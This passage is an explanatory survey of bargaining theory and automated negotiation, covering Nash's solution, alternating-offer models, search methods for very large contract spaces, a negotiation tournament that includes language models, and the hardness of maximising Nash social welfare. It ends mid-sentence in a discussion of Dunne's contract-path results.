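# Bargaining and cooperation over very large spaces of possible agreements

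## The classical bargaining problem and what it assumes

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory and economics that studies parties who can gain by acting together but want different terms. An employer and a union, for example, would both lose from a strike, yet they disagree about the wage. In the classical theory, the set of possible agreements is known, and the problem is to determine which one rational parties will choose. In many negotiations, the set is not known. A contract may have dozens of clauses, with more combinations than anyone could read, and the parties may add clauses that neither had in mind when the talks began. The *agreement space* is the set of all agreements the parties could in principle make, whether or not anyone has thought of them. How much of the classical theory still applies when the agreement space is very large depends on what the theory assumes.

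### Four deals between a bakery and a café

Suppose a bakery and a café are negotiating a supply contract and considering four possible deals. Each party assigns a number, called a utility, to each deal and to the outcome where they sign nothing.

| Deal | Bakery's utility | Café's utility | Gains over no contract | Product of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 2 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
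| A: high price, one year | 10 | 2 | 8 and 1 | 8 |
| B: middle price, one year | 7 | 4 | 5 and 3 | 15 |
| C: low price, one year | 3 | 6 | 1 and 5 | 5 |
| D: middle price, one month | 5 | 3 | 3 and 2 | 6 |

The pair (2, 1) is the *disagreement point* d, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. The *feasible set* S consists of the pairs of utilities that the possible agreements would give the parties. A move from D to B is a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. No Pareto improvement is possible from A, B or C, so these three deals lie on the *Pareto frontier*. Both parties want to move away from D, but any move along the frontier makes one party better off and the other worse off.

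For a long time economists thought that theory could not narrow the outcome any further. *Scientific Approaches and Techniques for Negotiation* (Gerding, van Bragt and La Poutré, 2000) recounts that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory, argued that one could say only that neither party will do worse than with no agreement and that no other deal will be better for both. A, B and C all meet these conditions. A *bargaining solution* is a rule that picks one outcome for any given feasible set and disagreement point.

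### Nash's solution

The best-known rule comes from the mathematician John Nash. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two highly rational people of equal bargaining skill, each of whom can compare his own desires accurately and knows the other's tastes in full. He measured their preferences with von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, in which a lottery's value is the average of its prizes' values, weighted by their probabilities. If the bakery rates B at 7 and D at 5, it rates a fair coin toss between them at 6. The scale has no natural zero or unit, like the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

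Lotteries also fill in the feasible set. The parties can agree to toss a coin between two deals, so S contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points, which makes it convex. Nash assumed too that S is compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its own edge. This guarantees that a maximum exists. He then placed three conditions on the solution:

- A point cannot be the solution if another feasible point gives both parties more.
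- If the solution of a large set also lies in a smaller set contained in it, it is the solution of the smaller set as well.
- If the set looks the same when the parties swap places, they gain equally.

Later accounts, including one by Gerding and colleagues, usually list four axioms, adding that the outcome must not depend on how anyone's utility scale is calibrated. Nash's own paper already includes this requirement in its definition of utility.

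Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all of this. It selects the point of S, among those at least as good as d for both parties, that solves

max (u1 − d1)(u2 − d2).

The quantity being maximised, called the *Nash product*, is highest for deal B in the example, at 5 × 3 = 15. Allowing lotteries over the four deals does not change the answer. A coin toss between A and C gives expected gains of 4.5 and 3, with a product of 13.5, and no other lottery reaches 15.

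Multiplying the gains instead of adding them makes the choice of utility scale irrelevant. A has the largest sum of gains, at 9. Tripling all the café's utilities would leave its preferences unchanged, but C would then have the largest sum, at 16. B would still have the largest product, because every product would triple.

The example can illustrate the proof. Dividing the bakery's gains by 5 and the café's by 3 moves B to the point (1, 1). Deal A then lies at (1.6, 0.33) and C at (0.2, 1.67), and the coordinates of each add up to less than 2. No feasible point can have a sum above 2, because the line from it to (1, 1) would then contain points with a product above 1, and B would not have maximized the product. The whole feasible set therefore fits inside a square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side on the line where the sum equals 2. In that square, the third condition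 requires equal gains, and the first then requires (1, 1). The second condition ensures that the solution stays at (1, 1) when the points that were not feasible are removed from the square.

That second condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, has drawn the most criticism. Kalai and Smorodinsky used other axioms to derive a different solution in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975).

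The problem is simpler if the utilities in the table are amounts of money and the parties can add a payment to any deal. Their gains can then be added up, and the total is the *surplus* of the agreement. Nash's solution in this case is to choose the deal with the largest surplus and divide that surplus equally. The bakery and the café sign A, which has a surplus of 9, and the bakery pays the café 3.5 so that each gains 4.5. Finding the best deal is now separate from dividing its surplus, and it is easy here because there are only four deals to compare.

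### Equilibrium and alternating offers

Nash's axioms describe the outcome of bargaining but not the process that leads to it. Models of that process usually predict that parties who choose their moves separately will play a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) made this the basic concept for games in which players act without collaborating or communicating.

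An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, two prisoners get two years each if both stay silent and five each if both confess, while a prisoner who confesses alone gets one year and leaves the other with ten. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess, although both would prefer joint silence. The game goes back to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who had colleagues play it a hundred times in early 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* credits the prison story to Albert Tucker.

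A bargaining game can also have too many equilibria. In one such game, two people simultaneously demand shares of a dollar, and each gets what he demanded only if the demands total no more than a dollar. Any two demands that total exactly one dollar are an equilibrium. So are two demands for the whole dollar, since neither person can gain by changing only his own demand.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein obtained a single prediction in 1982 by letting the parties take turns. One proposes a division of a surplus of size 1, and the other either accepts or makes a counter-offer one period later, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each period of delay multiplies the value of any share by a *discount factor* δ between 0 and 1. Rubinstein considered only equilibria in which neither party relies on a threat it would not carry out. Call the proposer's share x. A responder who refuses becomes the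 proposer one period later, which is worth δx to him now, so the proposer must offer him δx and has no reason to offer more. The shares add up to 1, so x + δx = 1 and x = 1/(1 + δ). The parties agree at once, and with δ = 0.9 the proposer gets about 0.53. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains that as the time between offers shrinks, δ approaches 1, the advantage of moving first disappears, and the division approaches the Nash solution. If one party is more patient, the limit is a weighted version of that solution, in which a party that discounts the future at half the other's rate gets two thirds. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) shows that the outcome also approaches the Nash solution when the pressure to agree comes from a risk that the talks break down.

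Even this result depends on which agreements are available. If the parties can divide the dollar only into whole cents and δ is above 0.99, every division is an equilibrium outcome again. The 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues argues that this case is unusual because bargainers normally perceive the amounts at stake more finely than the loss from delay.

### How fast the space grows

Nash illustrated his solution with two people, Bill and Jack, who barter nine goods. Either person can end up with each good, so there are 2^9 = 512 possible allocations. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. A reader could check all 512 allocations by hand, but each additional good doubles the number, and a hundred goods allow more than 10^30.

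The number of possible contracts grows in the same way. Researchers in automated negotiation, where programs bargain on behalf of their users, usually describe a deal as a list of issues, such as price, delivery date and warranty, with one value chosen for each. If there are n issues with k values each, there are k^n possible deals. *A Baseline for Non-Linear Bilateral Negotiations*, by Aydoğan, Jonker and colleagues, reports on a 2014 competition between such programs. Its scenarios had 10, 30 and 50 issues with ten values each, which gives 10^10, 10^30 and 10^50 possible deals. A computer that checks a billion deals a second would get through 10^10 in ten seconds, but 10^30 would take about 3 × 10^13 years, more than two thousand times the age of the universe. Aydoğan and colleagues call even 10^10 deals too many to evaluate exhaustively. The programs had three minutes for each negotiation,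 so checking every deal in the smallest scenario would have meant evaluating more than fifty million a second.

A problem with many possible deals can still be easy. Bill's utility for a bundle of goods is the sum of his utilities for the goods in it. A party with preferences like that can find its favourite among 10^30 deals with only 300 checks, by choosing the best value on each issue separately. The organisers of the 2014 competition ruled out this method by making the worth of a value on one issue depend on the values chosen for others. Computer scientists call a problem *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as they grow. Nobody therefore knows a fast method that works for every case of an NP-hard problem.

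A space of 10^30 deals still counts as listed, because someone has written down the issues and their possible values. Anybody can tell whether a proposal belongs to the space, and a program could print every deal in order, given enough time. An *open-ended space* is one that the parties cannot list in advance, such as all texts or all programs. A computer could print strings of letters forever, shortest first, without showing the parties which ones describe a workable deal. The bakery and the café may haggle over price and duration for weeks before somebody suggests that the bakery run its own counter inside the café, a deal that was always in the agreement space but that nobody had listed. An open-ended space can even lack a best agreement, if for every text there is another that does slightly better. Nash's assumption of compactness excludes this case.

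### What the theory takes for granted

Nash's method begins once the deals have become points on a graph. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) wrote that what the parties can do is "not regarded as essential information"; the model includes only their attitudes to the results. This loses nothing when there are four deals, but with 10^30, converting the deals to points may be most of the work. The calculation that picked deal B rests on five assumptions: the parties know their options, they know what each option is worth to them without spending time or money to find out, they can compute the best one, each knows the other's values, and both will keep the agreement.

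Theorists have deliberately left out how bargainers discover their options. In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues mention the question of how bargainers determine what is jointly feasible, but set it aside as psychological. If nobody thinks of the counter in the café, B still has the highest Nash product of the listed deals, so the parties agree to B and may miss much of the possible gain.

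Nash also assumed that a person offered any two prospects can tell which he prefers or that he likes them equally. The bakery, however, has to estimate a year of wages and flour prices before it can assign deal B a value of 7, and a deal with different terms needs a new estimate. Because each estimate takes work, the bakery must also decide which deals to examine at all, and Nash's model doesn't include that decision.

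Gerding and colleagues point out that game theorists commonly assume that players have unlimited computing capacity and perfect memory. Under that assumption, finding the best deal among 10^30 possible deals is no harder than finding it among four.

The assumption that each side knows the other's values matters because a party can gain by misstating its own. If the café convinced the bakery that A, B and D would each ruin it, Nash's formula would select C, and the café's true gain would rise from 3 to 5. The standard way to relax this assumption, according to Gerding and colleagues, is to suppose that the other party belongs to one of a limited number of types, each with its own preferences and beliefs, and that everyone knows how probable each type is. When the issues interact, writing down the preferences of even one type may take 10^30 numbers.

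The last assumption is that the parties will keep their agreement. Nash makes this explicit in his 1953 paper, where he takes the joint plan to be enforceable. Without enforcement, if two prisoners have promised each other silence, each does better by confessing. Courts can enforce many contracts, but the contract must first settle what each side owes, and a one-year supply agreement may not cover what happens if the price of flour doubles.

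## How negotiating agents search for offers

Before a program can bargain over utilities, it has to find possible deals and calculate what each one is worth. Most early negotiation algorithms skipped this work, as de Jonge and Sierra point out in *NB3* (2014). Those algorithms aimed for a pair of utilities (u1, u2) and relied on the program being able to evaluate any deal immediately, and often on some deal having exactly the target utility.

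### One round of a negotiation

*Enabling Negotiating Agents to Explore Very Large Outcome Spaces* (Koça, Jonker and Baarslag, 2022) gives the example of a buyer, Bob, who has to agree with his supplier, Sally, on delivery dates for 100 shipments over the next year. Each shipment can arrive on any of 365 days, so there are 365^100, or about 10^256, possible schedules. Suppose Bob and Sally each have a program, called an agent, and the two agents take turns making offers. Neither agent can see the other side's preferences.

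When its turn comes, Bob's agent first decides how much utility to ask for. Many agents let the clock settle this, with a rule such as

target(t) = m + (M − m)(1 − t/T)^γ,

where t is the time elapsed, T is the deadline, M is the utility the agent hopes for and m is the least it would accept. The exponent γ sets the pace of the concessions. If M is 1, m is 0.4 and γ is 2, the target has fallen to 0.55 by half-time, which is three quarters of the way down. With γ = 0.2 it would still be at 0.92, and most of the concession would come just before the deadline. The simplest program in a 2026 tournament by de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, uses a rule of this form with γ = 2 to decide which offers to accept. Other agents watch the opponent instead of the clock and concede when it concedes.

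The agent then needs a schedule that fits the target. Koça and colleagues surveyed the agents entered from 2010 to 2021 in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a yearly contest whose 2014 edition had up to 10^50 possible deals. Half of the agents searched for offers whose utility to themselves was within a certain range. Another 20% looked for the offer closest to a single target, and 17% set a minimum for themselves and looked for the offer above it that would suit the opponent best.

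An agent that wants to suit its opponent has to guess what the opponent likes. One old method is to consider the deals that meet the agent's own target and pick the one most similar to the opponent's last offer. If the opponent has just proposed a schedule full of Monday deliveries, it probably likes Mondays. A more ambitious method is to estimate the opponent's whole utility function from its offers so far.

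Some agents go further and estimate the chance that the opponent will accept. They can then compare offers by their expected worth, which is

P(accept) × (worth of the offer) + P(refuse) × (worth of carrying on).

Suppose continuing to negotiate is worth 0.4 to Bob. An offer worth 0.8 to him that Sally would accept with probability 0.3 has an expected worth of 0.52. An offer worth only 0.6 that she would accept with probability 0.8 has an expected worth of 0.56, so Bob's agent should make the smaller demand. If Sally's agent makes a counter-offer instead of accepting, Bob's agent repeats these steps with a lower target. The loop continues until someone accepts or walks away, or time runs out.

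How an agent concedes affects which deals it will ever propose. Koça and colleagues illustrate this with a buyer who wants a high-quality television at a low price and a seller who wants a high price and doesn't care about quality. A buyer who concedes evenly on both issues offers a low price for high quality, then an average price for moderate quality, and finally a high price for low quality. He never offers a high price for high quality, although the seller would like that deal as much as the last offer and the buyer would like it more. An agent that knows little about its opponent therefore benefits from making varied offers at each level of utility.

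The benefit of modelling the opponent is less clear. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues recount a 2022 test by Dave de Jonge of MiCRO, a strategy that neither models its opponent nor learns. On problems from four editions of the competition, MiCRO outperformed the strongest agents that had entered. Each party's utility in those problems was a sum over separate issues, and MiCRO did well by exploiting regularities in the problems. The problems may have been too easy for a more elaborate strategy to have an advantage.

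### Local optima and the mediator

When utility is a sum over separate issues, an agent can reach its favourite deal by improving one issue at a time. This no longer holds when issues depend on each other. Suppose the bakery and the café are considering two clauses. The bakery would deliver before the café opens, and the café would give the bakery's driver a key.

| Early delivery | Key for the driver | Bakery's utility |
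|---|---|---|
| No | No | 3 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | 8 |

Early delivery without a key leaves the driver waiting in the street, and a key without early delivery makes the bakery responsible for something it does not use. If the contract has neither clause, changing any one clause makes the bakery worse off. An agent that changes one clause at a time and keeps only improvements, a method called *hill climbing*, would stay at the contract worth 3 and never find the one worth 8. The contract worth 3 is a *local optimum*, a deal that no small change improves even though a better one exists further away.

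Real contracts can have a great many of these. Take a contract of n yes-or-no clauses and write x_i = 1 if clause i is in it and 0 if not. If only pairs of clauses affect each other, a party's utility is

u = c + Σ a_i x_i + Σ b_ij x_i x_j,

where a_i is the worth of clause i alone and b_ij is what clauses i and j add when both are present. In the table c is 3, early delivery alone is worth −2, the key alone −1, and the pair adds 8. With 100 clauses there are 100 numbers of the first kind and 4,950 of the second, so a party can write down its preferences in a short file. The file describes 2^100, or about 10^30, contracts, and finding the best of them is NP-hard in general.

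Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003), in *Negotiating Complex Contracts*, were among the first to design a negotiation method for contracts with interdependent issues. A mediator searches by proposing contracts, which the two agents can only accept or reject. If both accept one, the mediator continues the search from that contract. Neither agent has to reveal its utility function or think of an offer.

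Two hill climbers would soon get stuck under these rules, because most changes to a contract hurt somebody. Klein and colleagues therefore based their method on *simulated annealing*, a search technique that sometimes accepts a change for the worse. In the standard version, the probability of accepting a loss of size L is e^(−L/T), where T is a "temperature" that starts high and falls. At T = 2, the bakery would accept early delivery without a key, a loss of 2, about 37% of the time, and the mediator might then propose the key. At T = 0.5, it would accept the same loss less than 2% of the time. Early in the search, the agents can pass through bad contracts to reach good ones, and by the end they accept almost no changes except improvements. Klein and colleagues report that the method comes close to the highest possible social welfare (the sum of the parties' utilities) when issues depend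 on each other in pairs.

This works only if both agents are willing to accept losses that may be temporary. Suppose one clause commits the café to buying all its cakes from the bakery, so the bakery gains 4 and the café loses 1. Another has the bakery deliver on Sundays, so the café gains 4 and the bakery loses 1. The contract starts with neither clause, and each agent either accepts small losses early on or refuses every loss.

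| | Café accepts losses | Café refuses losses |
|---|---|---|
| **Bakery accepts losses** | 3 for each | Bakery −1, café 4 |
| **Bakery refuses losses** | Bakery 4, café −1 | 0 for each |

If both accept losses, both clauses enter the contract and each party gains 3. If only the café does, the contract gets the cake clause but not the Sunday clause, and the café cannot later remove the cake clause without the bakery's consent. Each agent therefore does better by refusing losses: it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other accepts them, and 0 instead of −1 if the other refuses. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and two agents that both reason this way gain nothing. The mediator cannot easily prevent this outcome because it sees only acceptances and refusals, so it cannot tell an agent that refuses small losses as a policy from one that would lose a lot.

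*Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts*, a companion article by Klein, Faratin and colleagues, proposes a refined version with a "parity-maintaining annealing mediator". It moves the annealing from the agents to the mediator, which is meant to keep the two sides even. Both sides must then trust the mediator. Klein and colleagues also describe a variant without a mediator, in which a die that both agents can see steers the search. De Jonge and Sierra object that the agents must still trust the die to be fair, and that both must have been built for the same strict protocol. The method also ignores deadlines.

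### Searching alone with branch and bound

De Jonge and Sierra wanted an agent that could search for deals on its own among selfish strangers, with limited time and no mediator. They tested it on the Negotiating Salesmen Problem, in which several salesmen each have cities to visit and each wants a short route. A salesman might give a remote city to a colleague who passes through it anyway and take over a nearer one in return. There are very many possible exchanges, and evaluating even one takes a lot of computation because the salesman has to find a short route through his new set of cities. This is the travelling salesman problem, a standard example of an NP-hard problem.

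The NB3 family of algorithms uses *branch and bound*, a search method that can rule out many deals without checking each one. Suppose Ann now travels 900 km and wants a deal that brings her below 800 km.

1. Ann's agent starts with the set of all possible deals, with no exchange decided yet.
2. It splits the set by deciding one exchange. One branch might contain every deal in which Ben takes Lyon from Ann, and another every deal in which Ann keeps it.
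3. For each branch it computes a *bound*, the best result that anyone could hope for in that branch however the remaining exchanges turn out. It needs a bound for Ann and one for Ben.
4. If the bound shows that Ann would travel at least 850 km in every deal in a branch, the agent sets the whole branch aside. It does the same if no deal in the branch could make Ben better off than he is already, because he would refuse them all.
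5. It picks the most promising of the remaining branches and splits it again. When it reaches a complete deal that is good enough for Ann and that Ben might accept, it can propose the deal.

Setting aside a branch in which ten decisions with ten options each remain open removes 10^10 deals in one step. How often the agent can do this depends on how tight its bounds are. If it knows only that Ann will travel at least 100 km, it will set aside almost nothing. Koça and colleagues therefore list the same worst-case running time for NB3 as for checking every deal.

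An NB3 agent searches and negotiates at the same time. It has time-dependent targets for its own utility and its opponents'. It must keep choosing between proposing the best deal found so far and searching longer for a better one, while other agents can sign deals that make some of its plans impossible. De Jonge and Sierra also drop the rule that agents take turns. Anyone may make a proposal at any time, and nobody has to reply, which suits negotiations with people better.

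They report that the agents cut their travel costs significantly and that the method still worked well as the problem grew more complex. It helped that the formula for everyone's utility was assumed to be public, so that only computing it took time. Ann's agent knows which cities Ben has and where they are, so it can estimate what a deal would save him, whereas Bob has no comparable information about Sally.

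De Jonge's *Negotiation Algorithms for Large Agreement Spaces* also uses the board game Diplomacy as a test. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and since no player is strong enough at the start to win alone, they have to make deals about who moves where. De Jonge and Sierra count 34 units on the board with about five to ten options each, which gives between 6 × 10^23 and 10^34 combinations of moves in a single turn. A game usually lasts more than 20 turns. A player's utility is the chance of winning, which no formula gives, so an agent has to estimate how much a promise of support in some province is worth. De Jonge and Sierra note that most Diplomacy programs of the time had no sensible way of negotiating and were vulnerable against people, who negotiate well. Researchers later applied machine learning to the game, and in 2022 János Kramár and colleagues described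 Diplomacy agents that negotiate contracts with each other about their moves.

### Reaching 10^250 possible deals

Koça and colleagues returned to the case in which utility is a sum over separate issues and asked how well an agent can search when it fully exploits that structure. Finding the agent's favourite deal is then trivial, but an agent that concedes needs deals with utilities of 0.90, then 0.85, then 0.80, and finding a deal with a given utility is harder. Random sampling finds few deals near the ends of the scale, because in a sum of 100 separate contributions, high and low ones mostly cancel out, and nearly all random deals have a utility close to the average.

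The BIDS algorithm chooses one date at a time and subtracts its value from the target. Suppose Bob's agent is looking for a schedule worth 0.70. BIDS starts with the last shipment and tries each date. A date that contributes 0.008 leaves 0.692 for the other 99 shipments to supply, and a date that contributes 0.003 leaves 0.697. Finding dates that supply each remainder is a smaller problem of the same kind. Followed literally, the method would branch 365 ways at every shipment, so three shipments alone could take 365^3, or nearly 49 million, calculations.

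BIDS avoids this by rounding. If the agent rounds every remainder to p decimal places, only about 10^p different remainders can occur at each shipment, and many branches arrive at the same one. The agent solves each smaller problem once and stores the answer in a table for reuse, a technique called *dynamic programming*. For n issues with k values each, the table has about n × 10^p entries and takes about n × k × 10^p steps to build. With 250 issues, ten values and p = 5, that is 250 million steps to cover 10^250 deals. Rounding introduces an error of up to 10^−p for each issue, or at most 0.0025 in total in this example, on a utility scale from 0 to 1. Once the table exists, finding an offer for a new target takes almost no time.

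Koça and colleagues tested BIDS on an ordinary laptop in two-minute negotiations and measured the largest number of issues on which an agent could make at least one offer. An agent with BIDS could handle up to 250 issues, beyond which the table took too long to build. The best entrant from the 2021 competition handled 25, and the entrants that listed every deal handled no more than 10. Simulated annealing and genetic algorithms, which mutate and recombine good deals, handled even more issues than BIDS, but their offers were further from the target utility. Their offers were also more varied than those of BIDS, which ranked in the middle for variety.

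These figures measure only search. In the test for scale, the opponent rejected every offer and replied at random, and the BIDS agent chose arbitrary targets. The test therefore produced no agreements and cannot show whether better search would lead to better deals. Finding the offer the opponent would like best is harder than matching a target. For this harder problem, BIDS samples offers above the agent's minimum and picks the one the opponent would like most, with no guarantee of how close it is to the best available.

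The method depends on utility being a sum. After choosing a date for the last shipment, the agent needs to know only how much utility is still missing to choose dates for the other 99. But if two deliveries on the same day save Bob a trip to the warehouse, the best dates for the other shipments depend on the date of the last one, and the table needs a separate entry for each possibility. If each of m earlier choices affects the choices still to come, the agent may need k^m entries for every amount of missing utility, and with ten values and 30 linked issues that is 10^30 again. An agent can still handle a contract in which a few clauses affect each other and the rest are independent. Other researchers have represented such dependencies as a graph and searched over that, but according to Koça and colleagues those methods do not extend to spaces of this size. The 10^50 deals of the 2014 competition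 were a harder problem than the 10^250 deals that BIDS can search, because the competition's issues depended on each other.

### Comparing the methods in one market

Negotiating programs can also learn their strategies. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues trace this research back to 2017, when Mike Lewis and colleagues trained a program to divide items with hidden values through dialogue, partly by having it negotiate with itself. A year later, He He and colleagues separated the choice of strategy from the choice of words. Both groups tested their programs in isolated two-party negotiations.

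The tournament that de Avila-Armenta and colleagues published in November 2026 put learned programs into a simulated freight market alongside the other kinds. Every shipper negotiates with every carrier at once, and each side gets six turns. They bargain only over price, so the tournament tests how programs concede and judge their opponents, but not whether they can find good deals in a large space of agreements. When the talks end, the standard Gale-Shapley procedure pairs shippers with carriers so that no shipper and carrier with a deal would both prefer each other to the partners they got. A carrier that has agreed on a high price can therefore still lose the shipper to a cheaper rival.

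Nine programs competed as both carriers and shippers, and all nine were present on both sides in 400 negotiations. In two further sets of 432 negotiations, the researchers made either carriers or shippers scarce by removing two of the nine programs from that side, covering all 36 possible pairs. The table gives the results for carriers. The margin is the price minus a reference price for the route, and a carrier without a partner scores zero.

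| Program | How it chooses its price | Average margin, balanced market | Found a partner, balanced market | Found a partner, scarce shippers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML2 | Imitates OPT2 and has a second model for accepting | $98.5 | 79% | 62% |
| RL | Learned by trial and error in isolated negotiations | $90.4 | 62% | 16% |
| OPT2 | Maximises expected worth and extrapolates the opponent's offers | $83.5 | 80% | 69% |
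| OPT | Maximises expected worth from the opponent's last offer | $79.8 | 79% | 76% |
| IS | Compares seven offers against 24 guesses of the opponent's limit | $71.4 | 69% | 23% |
| ML | Imitates OPT2 | $46.4 | 89% | 86% |
| RL2 | Learned by trial and error against rivals | $28.7 | 92% | 92% |
| RV | Follows R, but weighs closing now against continuing | −$21.8 | 92% | 89% |
| R | Concedes by a fixed schedule | −$45.8 | 93% | 94% |

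The differences among the top four in the balanced market could be due to chance. The two rule-based programs nearly always found a partner, but on average they sold below the reference price. RL was trained in negotiations without rivals and rewarded for closing at a good price, so it never lost a customer to a cheaper carrier during training. This did no harm when carriers were scarce, and RL beat all eight rivals, but it found a partner only 16% of the time when shippers were scarce.

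RL2 had trained against rivals and kept finding partners, but it earned little. During training it ran only one negotiation at a time, so it never learned to use the state of its other negotiations. In one case the researchers traced, RL2 was a shipper and opened by offering about 94% of the most it could pay, and the carrier accepted at once. RL2 did significantly worse than every other shipper in two of the three market conditions. No other difference between shippers was statistically significant in any condition, so the elaborate methods that helped carriers gave shippers no measurable advantage.

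De Avila-Armenta and colleagues also tested nine language models in a smaller version of the market, with 40 negotiations per model in each role. Each model received its price limits and the history of the negotiation and replied with an offer, an acceptance or a refusal. Its rivals were R, OPT2 and ML2. Against OPT2 and ML2, the models lost 32 of 36 comparisons by a significant margin and won none. Against R, they lost ten, won four and left four undecided. Two of the four wins went to models that often failed to close a deal and scored zero, which beat R's average loss of $61. The best model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, made an average profit of $1,264 as a shipper, more than any of the three rivals, although 40 negotiations were too few to rule out luck.

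The results have several limits. The prices are synthetic, the researchers did not tune the nine programs, and all four researchers work for Freight Technologies, a company that sells automated freight brokering. The study used openly available language models with at most 72 billion parameters, from families released by early 2025, and gave each a single fixed prompt. Their losses are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform. One of the largest, DeepSeek-R1 with 70 billion parameters, found a partner in only 2.5% of its negotiations, mainly because it ran too slowly on the researchers' workstation to answer within the 90-second limit.

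## Why good agreements are hard to compute and to communicate

The number of possible deals is a poor measure of how hard a negotiation is, so it helps to consider three requirements separately. Finding the best deal takes computation, even for someone who knows both parties' preferences. Moving to that deal may take many intermediate agreements if the parties insist on gaining from each one. And since each party knows only its own preferences, they must exchange enough messages to identify the best deal. Any of these requirements can be enormous while the others are small.

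### Dividing items that cannot be split

Suppose two heirs have to divide some furniture. They agree on what every piece is worth, the worth of a group of pieces is the sum of its parts, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If the furniture is worth V in total and one heir gets pieces worth x, the Nash product is

x(V − x) = V²/4 − (x − V/2)².

A square is never negative, so the product cannot exceed V²/4, and it equals V²/4 only when x = V/2. The heirs can therefore reach V²/4 if and only if the pieces split into two groups of equal value. Pieces worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 can be split this way, because 8 + 7 and 6 + 5 + 4 both make 15, and the product is 225. Pieces worth 8, 8, 8, 3 and 3 also total 30, but no group adds up to 15, so the best split is 16 and 14, with a product of 224.

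The *partition problem*, a standard NP-hard problem, is to decide whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. A program that could always maximise the Nash product would solve it. If each number is the value of one item to both parties, and the numbers sum to V, then an equal split exists exactly when the maximum Nash product is V²/4. Maximising the Nash product with indivisible items is therefore NP-hard too, even with two parties, additive values and no private information.

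The problem is hard only when the values have many digits. If the values are small whole numbers, dynamic programming solves it with a table of every total that some group of pieces can add up to. For a hundred pieces worth up to 1,000 each, this takes at most ten million steps. With 30-digit values, the table could be too long to store.

Lotteries, which Nash allowed, also remove the difficulty in this example. The heirs can toss a coin for all the furniture, which gives each an expected value of V/2 without anyone studying the list, although one of them gets nothing. Lotteries do not help when finding even one good contract is hard. If two parties had the same preferences over 100 interacting clauses, the Nash solution would be their shared favourite contract, which is NP-hard to find in general.

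### How close an approximation can get

Parties who cannot find the best division may settle for one that is nearly as good. Researchers usually measure how good a division is by its *Nash social welfare*, which for n parties is the nth root of the product of their utilities. When all parties have the same additive values, as the heirs do, they can use fast methods to get as close to the maximum as they like. *An Additive Approximation Scheme for the Nash Social Welfare Maximization* (Inoue and Kobayashi, 2022) gives a method that keeps the error below any chosen fraction of the value of the most valuable item.

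Much less is possible when there are many parties and their values differ. *A Better-than-e^(1/e) Approximation Algorithm for Nash Social Welfare under Additive Valuations* (Viswanathan, 2026) gives the best known guarantee, with an algorithm that comes within a factor slightly better than 1.44 of the maximum, or about 69% of it. This was the first improvement in more than eight years. *APX-Hardness of Maximizing Nash Social Welfare with Indivisible Items* (2015) proved that getting within some constant factor of the maximum is NP-hard. Later work put that factor at about 1.069, and *Improved Hardness Results for Nash Social Welfare, Budgeted Allocation and GAP* (Viswanathan, 2026) raised it to 1.076 by assuming the unique games conjecture, an unproven claim about the difficulty of a related problem. Nobody knows whether a fast algorithm could guarantee a share between 69% and about 93%.

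These guarantees assume that the parties get nothing if they disagree. Suppose instead that each heir has an outside option worth 14.5. With the first list of furniture, the equal split gives each a gain of 0.5. With the second list, no division benefits both. The maximum product of the gains is positive exactly when an equal split exists, so an algorithm that guaranteed even a millionth of that maximum would solve the partition problem.

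The difficulty also depends on details of the parties' values that a negotiator might not notice. Akrami, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Maximizing Nash Social Welfare in 2-Value Instances*, studied problems in which every party values every item at either p or q. If p divides q, as with 1 and 5, their algorithm finds the best allocation in *polynomial time*, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If p is at least 3 and shares no factor with q, as with 3 and 5, the problem is NP-hard. *Maximizing p-Mean Social Welfare in the High-Multiplicity Setting* (2026) proves that the problem can be NP-hard with only three kinds of item when there are many parties. When items are worth more together than apart, approximating the maximum is also NP-hard, according to *NP-Hardness of Approximating Nash Social Welfare with Supermodular Valuations* (2025).

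### Getting there one acceptable deal at a time

Even if an adviser has computed the best allocation and told one party what it is, the other party may still refuse to move to it directly. *Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation* (Dunne, 2011) examines negotiations in which each deal must move exactly one item from one owner to another and raise the sum of the parties' utilities, so that whoever gains can compensate whoever loses and still come out ahead.

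In one of Dunne's examples, two parties own four items between them. The table lists what the first party holds after each deal; the second party holds the rest. Every allocation not in the table has a total utility of 0.

| Deals made | First party's items | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2, 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 2, 3, 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 2, 4 | 7 |
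| 7 | 1, 2, 4 | 8 |

The first party starts with nothing and ends with items 1, 2 and 4. This takes seven transfers instead of three, and item 1 changes hands three times, because at every stage only one transfer raises the total. After the first deal, for example, handing over item 2 would leave the first party with items 1 and 2 and lower the total from 2 to 0.

The example works because two allocations on the path are a single transfer apart only if one directly follows the other, so there are no shortcuts. Coding theorists have studied such paths since the 1950s under the name "snake-in-the-box". From their results, Dunne concludes that with m items, where m is at least 7, the shortest acceptable path can need at least

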